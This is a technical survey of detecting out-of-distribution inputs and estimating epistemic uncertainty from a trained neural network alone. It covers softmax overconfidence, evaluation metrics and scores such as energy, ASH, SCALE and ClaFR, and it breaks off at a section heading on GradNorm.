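# Detecting unfamiliar inputs and estimating epistemic uncertainty from a finished neural network alone

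## The problem and the terms it needs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. It is part of uncertainty quantification, the branch of machine learning that estimates how much to trust a prediction. It is needed because a neural network returns an answer for any input of the right size. A network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions will also assign a photograph of a car to a lesion class, possibly with high probability.

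Most remedies need the training data or a new round of training, and people who use a published network often have access to neither. Begon and Geurts, in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, list the usual reasons the data is unavailable: medical and personal data are private, some datasets are too large to pass around, companies do not like to share data with competitors, and some data gets lost. Such users have only the network, whose structure and weights they can inspect, and the input in question.

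### How a classifier arrives at a probability

A classifier works in two stages. A long stack of layers turns the input *x* into a list of numbers, the penultimate features *h*. A last linear layer then computes one number per class from *h*, called the logit: $z_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$, where $w_k$ holds the weights for class *k* and $b_k$ is a constant. Logits can take any value, so the network converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

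$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Users commonly read the largest of these as the network's confidence.

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 1004, 1001 and 1000 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known classes, so none can go to "none of these". A confident output therefore means only that one known class fits much better than the others, which can happen even when that class fits poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs. If an airplane happens to have features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one of them, although it looks like neither. Training did not reward the network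 for learning what distinguishes both animals from airplanes.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak, a ReLU network's top probability approaches 1 as almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor. ReLU networks, a large family, pass their intermediate values through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes them piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many regions and every logit is a linear function of the input within each one. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there, and each logit then changes at a constant rate. The condition is that no two classes have identical slopes in that region, which ensures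 that the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit. Doubling the logits in the example above raises the top probability from 0.936 to 0.997.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tried the construction anyway, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network reached 99.9% confidence on random noise after the noise was scaled by a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. The network was less overconfident on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where its top probability averaged 0.800, against 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images. This difference could help detect unfamiliar inputs, but it is small given that the network has no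 class for digits.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Li and colleagues distinguish two ways the source can differ. Under a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the same labels still apply, as when a network trained on handwritten characters receives typed ones. Under a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the network does not have, so none of the answers it can give is correct. Researchers also call OOD inputs near or far, depending on how closely they resemble the training data.

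Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for inputs outside the training categories, which excludes covariate shift. This matters in practice because a user may well prefer a network to classify a noisy photograph rather than reject it, whereas the network has no correct label for a photograph of an unknown class. The paper also separates OOD detection from misclassification detection, which looks for wrong answers on in-distribution inputs. In experiments, researchers usually treat one dataset as in-distribution and an unrelated one as OOD.

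### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is due to the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. For example, a network may be uncertain about a clear photograph of an animal absent from its training data, and training on labelled photographs of that animal would resolve this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness or ambiguity in the data, which more data would not remove. A scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits the network has processed.

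A single softmax output does not distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) can come from an ambiguous digit or from an unfamiliar animal. Li and colleagues studied this problem on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where many images show objects from several classes. Networks were much less certain about these images than about others, although the images are in-distribution by construction. Given a random pair of one such image and one OOD image, scores based on the networks' outputs ranked the two correctly only about 60% of the time.

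The usual formula for epistemic uncertainty needs more than one model. Suppose the training data leaves many settings of the weights θ plausible, and let the posterior describe how plausible each one is. Each setting gives its own prediction for the input. The epistemic uncertainty is then the mutual information between the label *y* and the weights, given the training data *D*:

$$I(y;\theta \mid x, D) = H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y \mid x,\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(y \mid x,\theta)\big]$$

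Here $H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, in nats. The formula takes the entropy of the averaged prediction, which represents total uncertainty, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions, which represents the aleatoric part. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from learning the true weights.

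If two equally weighted models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for two classes, their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats. The difference, about 0.37 nats, is epistemic uncertainty. If both models instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same, but each model's prediction also has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the difference is zero. The two cases can be distinguished only by whether the models disagree, which the averaged output doesn't show.

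The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question both the measures and the idea that the two parts should add up to a total. Among other things, they object that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance, a point repeated in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026). If complete ignorance means that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for the first class, mutual information is 0.19 nats, about half the value for the two opposed models above.

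*An Isotropic Approach* therefore uses variances. For each class, the epistemic part is the variance of the predicted probability across models, which is 0.16 for the opposed pair and zero for the agreeing pair. According to the paper, this version avoids the objections. But the variance for the flat spread just described is 0.083, again about half the value for the opposed pair, so whether the version avoids them seems to depend on how one defines complete ignorance.

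Both formulas have the same problem with a finished network, which has only one setting of the weights and so makes one prediction for each input. The average over models equals that prediction, so the two entropies cancel and the mutual information is zero for every input, familiar or not. Ensembles and Bayesian approximations avoid this by using additional models. A method confined to one network needs a substitute for disagreement between models, such as how much the prediction changes when the weights or the input change slightly.

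High epistemic uncertainty also differs from being OOD. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior would shrink to a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty would vanish everywhere, but OOD inputs would still exist. This assumes that in-distribution data can fully determine the weights. In a very large network, different settings might produce the same outputs on all such data but different outputs elsewhere. Even so, the argument is a reason for caution in treating success at OOD detection as proof that a score measures epistemic uncertainty.

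### What a method has access to

Surveys sort detection methods by whether they change the network or by when they need data. Lu and colleagues divide them into training-driven and training-agnostic methods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that act during training, those that must be calibrated on data after training, and those that need only the input at the time of use. For someone who has only the network, it helps to split the calibration methods by how much data they need.

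| Available to the user | Examples of methods |
|---|---|
| Test input and weights only | Highest softmax probability; entropy of the softmax output; largest logit; gradient scores |
| Some in-distribution samples as well | Distance to the nearest neighbours among stored features; temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a fitted constant |
| The full training set | Mahalanobis distance to the class averages; Laplace approximations, which fit a bell-shaped posterior around the trained weights |
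| Permission to retrain | Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure on a set of example outliers; ensembles |

A post-hoc method leaves the network's weights unchanged. The first three rows are all post-hoc, but only the first is data-free. For example, the Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features *h* lie from the nearest class average, after correcting for how much the features normally vary. It is post-hoc but not data-free, because computing the averages and the covariance requires labelled in-distribution data. Nearest-neighbour methods are not data-free either, because they need a stored set of in-distribution features. The second and third rows differ in degree, since a large enough sample can stand in for the training set.

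Some methods fall outside the table because they depend on how the network was built. Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, give the example of Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at test time and compares the resulting predictions. Its standard form requires a network trained with dropout layers.

A method can also depend on data through its settings. ODIN changes the input slightly before computing the softmax, and the step size of that change is adjustable. Begon and Geurts count ODIN as data-free only at its default settings, because tuning the step size requires samples. They add that the defaults came from experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the datasets on which they then tested the method.

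### The threshold

A method gives each input a single number as its score, and raising an alarm requires a cut-off. Begon and Geurts note that the ideal score would be the ratio between the density of OOD inputs and the density of in-distribution inputs at the point in question, but a user knows neither density. The scores used in practice have arbitrary scales. Begon and Geurts recorded several of them, all with high values meaning unfamiliar, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, using images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as the OOD set. For one minus the highest probability, the middle half of the in-distribution images lay between 0.000 and 0.003, and the middle half of the OOD images between 0.014 and 0.339. For the negative length of the feature vector, the ranges were −6.97 to −5.78 and −6.63 to −5.46, which mostly overlap. A reasonable cut-off for the first score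 is easy to pick when both distributions are known, but without them there is little reason to choose 0.01 over 0.1, and the right value differs from one architecture to the next.

Choosing a cut-off for the score is easy with some in-distribution inputs. A user who has 200 of them and accepts a 5% rate of false alarms sets the cut-off so that ten of the 200 would trigger an alarm. For a user who has none, Begon and Geurts suggest collecting inputs while the network is in service. Someone can label a few of these by hand. Otherwise, a user who can guess the share of OOD inputs can flag that share, starting from the most unfamiliar. If the OOD inputs are stable and score very differently from the rest, a clustering procedure can find the gap. The score is therefore "data-free", but setting the cut-off requires either a modest number of in-distribution inputs or an assumption about what will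 arrive.

### Measuring how well a score detects OOD inputs

To avoid choosing a threshold, most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input ranks as less familiar than a random in-distribution one. A perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. With its highest class probability as the familiarity score, the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 85.0% at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers.

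The AUROC depends on whether high or low scores count as unfamiliar. Reversing the score flips the order of every untied pair, and ties count as half either way, so an AUROC of *a* becomes 1 − *a*. An AUROC far below 50% therefore means that the score separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order. For example, Wang and Ji report an AUROC of 10.73% for GradNorm, a score computed from the size of a parameter gradient, with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and house numbers as OOD. Reversing the score would give 89.27%. A user without OOD examples cannot test which direction is right, so a data-free method has to fix its direction in advance.

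The AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. If OOD inputs count as the positives, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that raise an alarm. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on how common OOD inputs are. If a detector flags 90% of OOD inputs and 10% of in-distribution ones, 90% of its alarms are correct when the two groups are equally large, but only about 8% are correct when one input in a hundred is OOD. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the common preference for the AUPR on unbalanced data, because it exposes this drop in precision. Begon and Geurts prefer the AUROC because the true proportion of OOD inputs is typically unknown. Both positions are sensible, and AUPR values from tests with different proportions are not comparable.

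The FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. These errors are called false positives because the in-distribution class counts as positive here. The FPR95 can look much worse than the AUROC for the same score. The network with an AUROC of 85.0% had an FPR95 of 78.3%, which means it accepted nearly four in five house numbers. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet as in-distribution and found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores that use only the outputs. Someone planning to deploy a detector should probably look at the FPR95 first.

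### Measuring whether a score predicts mistakes

Uncertainty can also indicate which predictions are likely to be wrong. The most common measure here is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a network makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and 80 are correct, that bin has a gap of 10 percentage points.

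ECE cannot compare the methods at issue here. It depends only on the network's probabilities and the correct labels, so a post-hoc score that doesn't change the probabilities doesn't change the ECE. Wang and Ji explain that every method they compared on a given network would therefore have received the same value. Randomly generated scores would receive that value too. The score also cannot replace the confidence in the calculation because, as *ZigZag* (2022) notes, ECE requires uncertainty in the form of a probability. A gradient norm of 37, for example, does not correspond to any expected share of correct answers.

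One can still test how a score orders inputs. *JUCAL* (2026) calls this relative uncertainty, as opposed to the absolute scale that calibration adjusts. Stretching or squeezing a score doesn't change any ranking measure, as long as the order stays the same.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, introduced a ranking measure for this purpose, the relative area under the lift curve, or rAULC. One orders all predictions from least to most uncertain and computes the accuracy *F* among the first few, then among the first few more, up to the whole set. Dividing each accuracy by $F_R$, the accuracy under random ordering, gives the lift. With *N* predictions,

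$$\text{AULC} = -1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{F(q_i)}{F_R(q_i)}$$

where $q_i$ marks the first *i* predictions. The rAULC is this value divided by the AULC of a perfect ordering, which puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one.

Suppose a network gets two of four predictions right. With a perfect ordering, the accuracies over the first one, two, three and four predictions are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2. Random ordering gives 1/2 throughout, so dividing by 1/2 gives an average lift of 1.58 and an AULC of 0.58. A score that orders the predictions right, wrong, right, wrong has an average lift of 1.33 and an AULC of 0.33, so its rAULC is 0.33 divided by 0.58, or 0.57. The rAULC is always 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for random ordering. Negative values mean that the score ranks wrong answers as more certain. They can go well below −1 when the network makes few mistakes. Wang and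 Ji report −2.81 for GradNorm on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

A method that detects OOD inputs well may still be poor at predicting a classifier's mistakes. Postels and colleagues observe that one could detect OOD inputs without using the classifier, whereas predicting its mistakes requires information about its behaviour. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, softmax entropy had an rAULC, a measure of how well uncertainty predicts mistakes, of 0.708. DDU, which measures familiarity by the density of the features and needs special training, had 0.441, although methods of its type are competitive at OOD detection.

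A high rAULC is weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty in particular. A network errs on both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, so the best ordering uses both kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) proves that ordering by total uncertainty minimises the expected area under a closely related curve, which tracks the loss as one rejects uncertain predictions. The paper calls it questionable to judge purely epistemic scores on such a task. By that reasoning, a score could measure epistemic uncertainty extremely well and still have a lower rAULC than plain entropy.

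## Scores read from the outputs and activations in one forward pass

An ordinary prediction, or forward pass, produces the features *h*, the logits $z_k$ and the probabilities $p_k$. A simple function of any of these can serve as a score for flagging unfamiliar inputs, and it adds almost no computation to the prediction. A method that needs gradients or several passes therefore has to outperform such scores to justify its extra computation.

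### Scores from the logits and probabilities

The table gives four common scores for the logits used earlier, (4, 1, 0), and for the same logits after adding −3 to each.

| Score | Formula | A high value means | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (1, −2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $\max_k p_k$ | familiar | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | unfamiliar | 0.274 | 0.274 |
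| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | familiar | 4 | 1 |
| Energy score | $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | familiar | 4.066 | 1.066 |

The shift doesn't change the probabilities, so the first two scores stay the same, but it lowers the maximum logit and the energy score by 3. Only these last two scores can therefore reflect that an input fits even its best class poorly.

The energy score always equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the maximum probability, or 4 + 0.066 in this example. The second term is nearly zero for a confident prediction, so the energy score and the maximum logit usually rank inputs in much the same way.

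The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same constant to all of an input's logits leaves it unchanged. Training therefore does not directly make the overall level of the logits a sign of familiarity, and whether the level helps detect unfamiliar inputs has to be tested empirically.

Generalised entropy (GEN) keeps to the probabilities but weights them differently. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the formula as

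$$G = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,\big(1-p_{(m)}\big)^{\gamma}$$

where $p_{(m)}$ is the *m*-th largest probability, *M* is the number of top classes to include, and γ is an exponent. High values, meaning values near zero, indicate a familiar input. A small exponent magnifies slight departures from certainty. With γ = 1, a drop in the top probability from 0.999 to 0.99 changes its term by about 4% of the largest possible value. With γ = 0.1, the same drop changes it by about 15%.

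*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared most of these scores on a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. On three far OOD datasets, the average AUROC was 85.2% for the maximum probability, 89.5% for the energy score, 89.6% for the maximum logit and 89.8% for GEN. On two near OOD datasets, all four averaged between 75.9% and 76.9%. The level of the logits seems to help with images that look very different from the training data, but hardly at all with similar ones. GEN did as well as the energy score without using the level, which suggests that the maximum probability also discards useful information about the smaller probabilities.

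### Length, angle and stored statistics

Begon and Geurts looked for further scores inside the network, and tested them on three architectures without using any samples to tune them. They began with the top logit, which splits into a length and an angle:

$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha_k + b_k$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of the predicted class. Training pushes this logit up for familiar inputs, so these should have long feature vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the class weights. Both the length and the angle can then serve as scores. The length alone did poorly, since a long feature vector can raise the logits of all classes at once. (GradNorm, the subject of the next section, in effect multiplies a feature length by an output score.)

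Their second source was the batch normalisation layers found in many image networks. These layers rescale each channel (one of the internal maps the network computes from an image) using a mean and variance stored during training. A finished network therefore contains some statistics of its training data, and a score can measure how far a new input departs from them.

The results depended heavily on the type of OOD input. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the departure from the stored channel means separated random noise from real images with an AUROC of 100%. On Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are much more like CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC was 34.2%, worse than guessing. A version of the angle that uses only the features with positive weights for the predicted class reached 97.3% on house numbers, compared with 91.9% for the maximum probability. On Tiny ImageNet it did slightly worse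 than the maximum probability, at 86.1% compared with 87.1%.

Since no single score was best in every test, Begon and Geurts added most of them together. They first standardised each score by its mean and spread on images of random noise, which anyone can generate, because the scores have very different ranges. The sum had an AUROC of 97.8% on both noise and house numbers and 88.9% on Tiny ImageNet. A linear classifier trained on these indicators with half of the actual OOD images did only a little better on Tiny ImageNet, at 90.8%.

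The main benefit of the sum is consistency. Begon and Geurts ranked 20 methods, including the supervised one, for nine combinations of network and training set. The sum's average rank stayed between 4.2 and 6.0, while the positive-weight angle's ranged from 3.1 to 13.7. A user without OOD examples cannot tell which score will suit the inputs that arrive, so a score that is rarely bad may be more useful than one that is excellent in some cases and poor in others.

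### Activation shaping

Activation shaping modifies the features *h* before the last layer and then computes the energy score from the new logits. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced a method of this kind called ASH, which has three steps:

1. Find the value below which a chosen share *p* of this input's own activations lie, for example 90%.
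2. Set the activations below that value to zero.
3. Leave the remaining ones alone (ASH-P), set them all to one constant (ASH-B), or multiply them all by one factor (ASH-S).

The factor in ASH-S is $e^r$, where $r = Q/Q_p$. $Q$ is the sum of all the activations, and $Q_p$ is the sum of those that survive the second step. SCALE, the method of Xu and colleagues, skips the second step and multiplies every activation by the same factor.

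Suppose an input has the activations (4, 3, 2, 1) and *p* is 50%. Then *Q* is 10, $Q_p$ is 7, *r* is 1.43 and the factor is 4.17. ASH-P gives (4, 3, 0, 0), ASH-B gives (5, 5, 0, 0), ASH-S gives (16.7, 12.5, 0, 0) and SCALE gives (16.7, 12.5, 8.3, 4.2). An input with the activations (7, 2, 1, 0) has the same total, but its two largest activations make up more of that total, so its factor is only 3.04. ASH-S and SCALE therefore raise the energy score most for inputs whose activations are spread evenly.

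This helps if familiar inputs have more even activations than unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues model the activations as draws from a normal distribution with negative values replaced by zero. They prove that if the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for familiar inputs, then for some range of *p* the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total for familiar inputs. SCALE then multiplies the activations of familiar inputs by a larger factor. Their measurements on ImageNet were consistent with a higher ratio for familiar inputs.

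Guglielmo and Masana checked the condition on the four main set-ups of OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests, and found that it failed in three. In their results, SCALE still had a higher AUROC than plain energy in three of the four. At least two of those gains therefore came where the condition fails, so the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works.

Researchers also disagree about pruning, the second step of ASH. Xu and colleagues argue that it harms detection and that all of the improvement comes from scaling. But Djurisic and colleagues, using different OOD datasets, found that removing the lowest 60% of activations and doing nothing else raised the average AUROC from 86.2% to 89.0%. When they removed 65% of the activations and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10, the AUROC was still 90.8%, so much of the useful information must lie in which activations are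 largest rather than in their exact values.

ReAct also modifies the features, but it caps the high values instead of removing the low ones, because unfamiliar inputs often produce a few abnormally large activations. The cap is a fixed percentile of the activations on the training data, so ReAct is post-hoc but not data-free. ASH computes its threshold from the input alone. When Djurisic and colleagues instead gave ASH-S a fixed threshold from the training data, the AUROC fell from 95.1% to 87.8% at *p* = 90%.

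The comparison by Xu and colleagues on the ImageNet ResNet-50 puts these methods alongside the simpler scores:

| Method | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD | FPR95, near OOD | FPR95, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 65.7% | 51.5% |
| Energy score | 75.9% | 89.5% | 68.6% | 38.4% |
| ReAct (uses training data) | 77.4% | 93.7% | 66.8% | 26.3% |
| ASH-S | 79.6% | 96.5% | 62.0% | 16.9% |
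| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | 59.8% | 16.5% |

Even the best of these accepted about 60% of the near OOD images at the usual threshold.

Changing the features can also change the predicted class. In experiments by Djurisic and colleagues, ReAct lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 73.8%, and ASH-S with *p* = 90% lowered it to 75.0%. In tests by Xu and colleagues, SCALE left accuracy unchanged. A user can avoid any loss by taking the class from the original features and using the modified ones only for the score, which requires one more pass through the last layer.

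The choice of *p* is a more serious problem. Xu and colleagues chose 85% for SCALE using a validation set that included OOD images, and the best values for ASH ranged from 65% to 95% depending on the variant and the training set. ASH and SCALE, like ODIN, are therefore data-free only at their default settings.

The scaling factor also relies on activations never being negative. A final ReLU in the feature extractor guarantees this, but Guglielmo and Masana point out that many newer architectures don't have one. With the activations (4, 1, −3, −4) and *p* = 50%, *Q* is −2 and *r* is −0.4, so SCALE shrinks the features instead of enlarging them. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) measured an average AUROC of 16.5% for ASH-S on Swin-B, one of these newer architectures, against 81.8% for the maximum softmax probability.

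DAVIS uses activations from one step earlier in the network. In most image classifiers, each entry of *h* is the average of a map of activations across the image, and averaging discards how high the peaks are and how much the values vary. DAVIS either replaces the average with the maximum or adds a multiple of the standard deviation to it, and then applies an existing score. On a ResNet-50, adding the standard deviation cut SCALE's FPR95 by about 8% in relative terms. Hassan and colleagues got their best results on newer networks by combining DAVIS with nearest-neighbour distances, which are not data-free.

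### Using the classifier's weights: ClaFR

The last-layer weights also carry information about the training data, since training shaped them to separate the known classes. In *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) use these weights to identify the directions in feature space that matter for those classes. Their method, ClaFR, measures how much of an input's feature vector lies along these directions.

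It finds the directions with a singular value decomposition, which writes the weight matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions in feature space. The diagonal of Σ holds one number per direction, the singular value, which is large if the class weights differ strongly along it. ClaFR keeps the directions with the largest singular values until these add up to about 90% of the total. Calling the kept directions $U_m$, the reconstruction error is the length of what remains of *h* after removing its component along them:

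$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\|h\|^2 - \|U_m^\top h\|^2}$$

A high error means the input is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues instead use the length of the kept component, $\|U_m^\top h\|$, as the score, and a high value means the input is familiar.

The two versions give the same ranking only if all feature vectors have the same length. Suppose the kept directions are the first two of three coordinates. The vector (6, 2, 3) has a kept length of 6.3 and an error of 3, while (2, 3, 6) has a kept length of 3.6 and an error of 6, so both versions rank the first as more familiar. Doubling the second vector raises its kept length to 7.2, so by kept length it now ranks as more familiar than the first, although its error has grown to 12. The pseudocode of Wang and colleagues avoids this problem by first scaling the features to length 1, but its final line uses the symbol for the unscaled features. An implementation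 should probably use the scaled ones.

ClaFR can use information that doesn't affect the outputs. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its class weight vectors span at most 1,000 dimensions. The features can vary in the remaining 1,048 or more dimensions without changing any logit, so no score based on logits or probabilities can detect this variation. The features of familiar inputs plausibly lie mostly inside the span, because the loss changes features only along combinations of the class weights. This doesn't guarantee that the component outside the span is small, and Wang and colleagues support the idea with experiments rather than a proof.

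ClaFR was tested against ten other post-hoc methods, with ImageNet as in-distribution and five OOD datasets. On a ResNet-50, its average AUROC was about 89%, against about 87% for the next best method, Neco, which uses the training data. Its average FPR95 was 41.8%, against 48.8% for the next best, ASH. On MobileNet, a smaller network, its lead was narrow, with an AUROC of 83.6% against 82.9% for ASH and an FPR95 of 54.2% against 56.2% for nearest neighbours. ClaFR took 0.012 milliseconds per image and 12 MiB of storage, compared with 8.26 milliseconds and 20 GiB for nearest neighbours. Its results changed little when the share of singular values ranged from 80% to 95%, so its exact setting matters less than ASH's.

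Methods that use training data still did better than ClaFR on several individual datasets. The largest gap was on ImageNet-O, the hardest of the five for most methods. With MobileNet, ClaFR had an AUROC of 68.7% there, while SSD and ViM, which model the distribution of the training features, had 80.4% and 78.2%. ViM was also better on photographs of textures, at 91.7% against 88.7%. With the ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour method had an FPR95 one to four percentage points lower than ClaFR's on three of the five datasets. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ClaFR had the best average AUROC, but ViM wrongly accepted fewer images of house numbers in both cases.

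The averages in these experiments look better than a typical user should expect because of how the networks were trained. Wang and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each class together and separates the classes, and they used a similar loss for the CIFAR networks. An ordinary downloaded classifier will not have such features. MobileNet is the fairer test because they used its officially released weights, and the advantage there was small.

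Wang and colleagues also compared ClaFR only with ASH-P, the variant that prunes without scaling, although Djurisic and colleagues had found it much weaker than the other two ASH variants on ImageNet. Both teams tested MobileNet on the same four OOD datasets, leaving out ImageNet-O. ClaFR's average AUROC on these datasets is 87.4%. ASH-P averages 87.8% in the tests by Wang and colleagues and 87.3% in the original tests, where ASH-B reached 92.1%. The two ASH-P results are close, so comparing across the papers seems reasonable. ClaFR is easy to run and needs little tuning, but the evidence does not show that it beats the best activation shaping method on a standard network.

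### What these scores indicate about epistemic uncertainty

An ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one can give the same probabilities, and therefore the same maximum probability, entropy and GEN. The energy score may still separate them. For example, a familiar but ambiguous image with the logits (6, 6, 0) and an unfamiliar one with the logits (1, 1, −5) have identical probabilities, but their energy scores are 6.69 and 1.69.

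But the energy score also drops for ambiguous inputs. Suppose two classes have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 and no bias terms, and familiar inputs have features of length 5. A clear example of the first class has logits (5, 0) and an energy score of 5.01. An example halfway between the classes has logits (3.54, 3.54) and an energy score of 4.23. An unfamiliar input whose features point towards the first class with a length of 4.5 scores 4.51, so it ranks as more familiar than the ambiguous one. A low energy score can therefore mean that an input is unfamiliar or that it is ambiguous.

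Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty is less of a problem for finding mistakes, because both kinds cause them. Begon and Geurts found that maximum probability and entropy were good at detecting misclassified in-distribution images. ODIN did worse at this, although it was often better than they were at detecting OOD inputs on ImageNet.

ClaFR's reconstruction error is more directly related to epistemic uncertainty if the training features had almost no component outside the kept directions. The training data would then barely constrain how the last-layer weights act on components outside those directions. Many different weights would fit the data equally well but give different predictions for an input with a large component outside them, so the error would indicate how much plausible models could disagree. A user with only the network cannot check this assumption, and the argument leaves out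 uncertainty about the earlier layers.

Nearly every score described here is unable to distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one if the earlier layers map both to the same features *h*. The logits, probabilities, shaped activations and reconstruction error are then identical, and only a score that uses those earlier layers, such as one based on batch-normalisation statistics, might tell the images apart.

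## GradNorm, and whether its gradients are needed

A parameter gradient is the set of rates at which an output or a loss changes with each of the network's weights. Backpropagation computes these rates by working backwards from the output through the layers, so a gradient could contain information about the earlier layers that the features *h* and the outputs lack. A detection method uses the size of the gradient to judge how familiar an input is, without adjusting the weights as training does.

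A loss compares the prediction with a target label, but nobody knows the right label for a new input, so detection methods that use gradients supply an artificial one. Researchers have made opposite predictions about whether large gradients indicate familiar or unfamiliar inputs, partly because they chose different targets.

### Larger gradients for unfamiliar inputs

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expected unfamiliar inputs to produce larger gradients. In training, the weights change most when the predictions are far from the correct labels, so Lee and AlRegib use the size of the gradient to measure how much the network would still have to learn. They compute the gradient using a label that marks every class as correct, which no training image has. To fit a familiar image to this label, the network would only have to connect features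 it already has to the label. For an unfamiliar image, it would also have to learn new features, which should require larger changes to the weights.

They first trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The gradients were small for new digits and much larger for images from four other datasets, and some layers separated the two groups more clearly than others. The loss values overlapped between datasets, so the gradients contained useful information that the loss alone did not.

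For their main experiments, Lee and AlRegib recorded the squared length of the gradient separately for each set of weights and biases in the network. They then trained a small second network on these values to tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and house numbers as OOD, this method had an AUROC of 99.8%, compared with 88.3% for the maximum softmax probability. On Tiny ImageNet it had 93.2%, while a version of the Mahalanobis distance with extra processing had 99.7%.

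Lee and AlRegib trained the second network on gradients from the same OOD dataset they tested it on, so these results don't apply to a user who has no OOD examples. The results also don't show whether unfamiliar inputs have larger gradients, because a trained detector can use a difference in either direction. Even with this training, the method performed at about chance on traffic signs with the mildest level of noise (an AUROC of 50.2%), although its AUROC was above 99.7% on every kind of corruption they reported for CIFAR-10 images.

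### Larger gradients for familiar inputs: GradNorm

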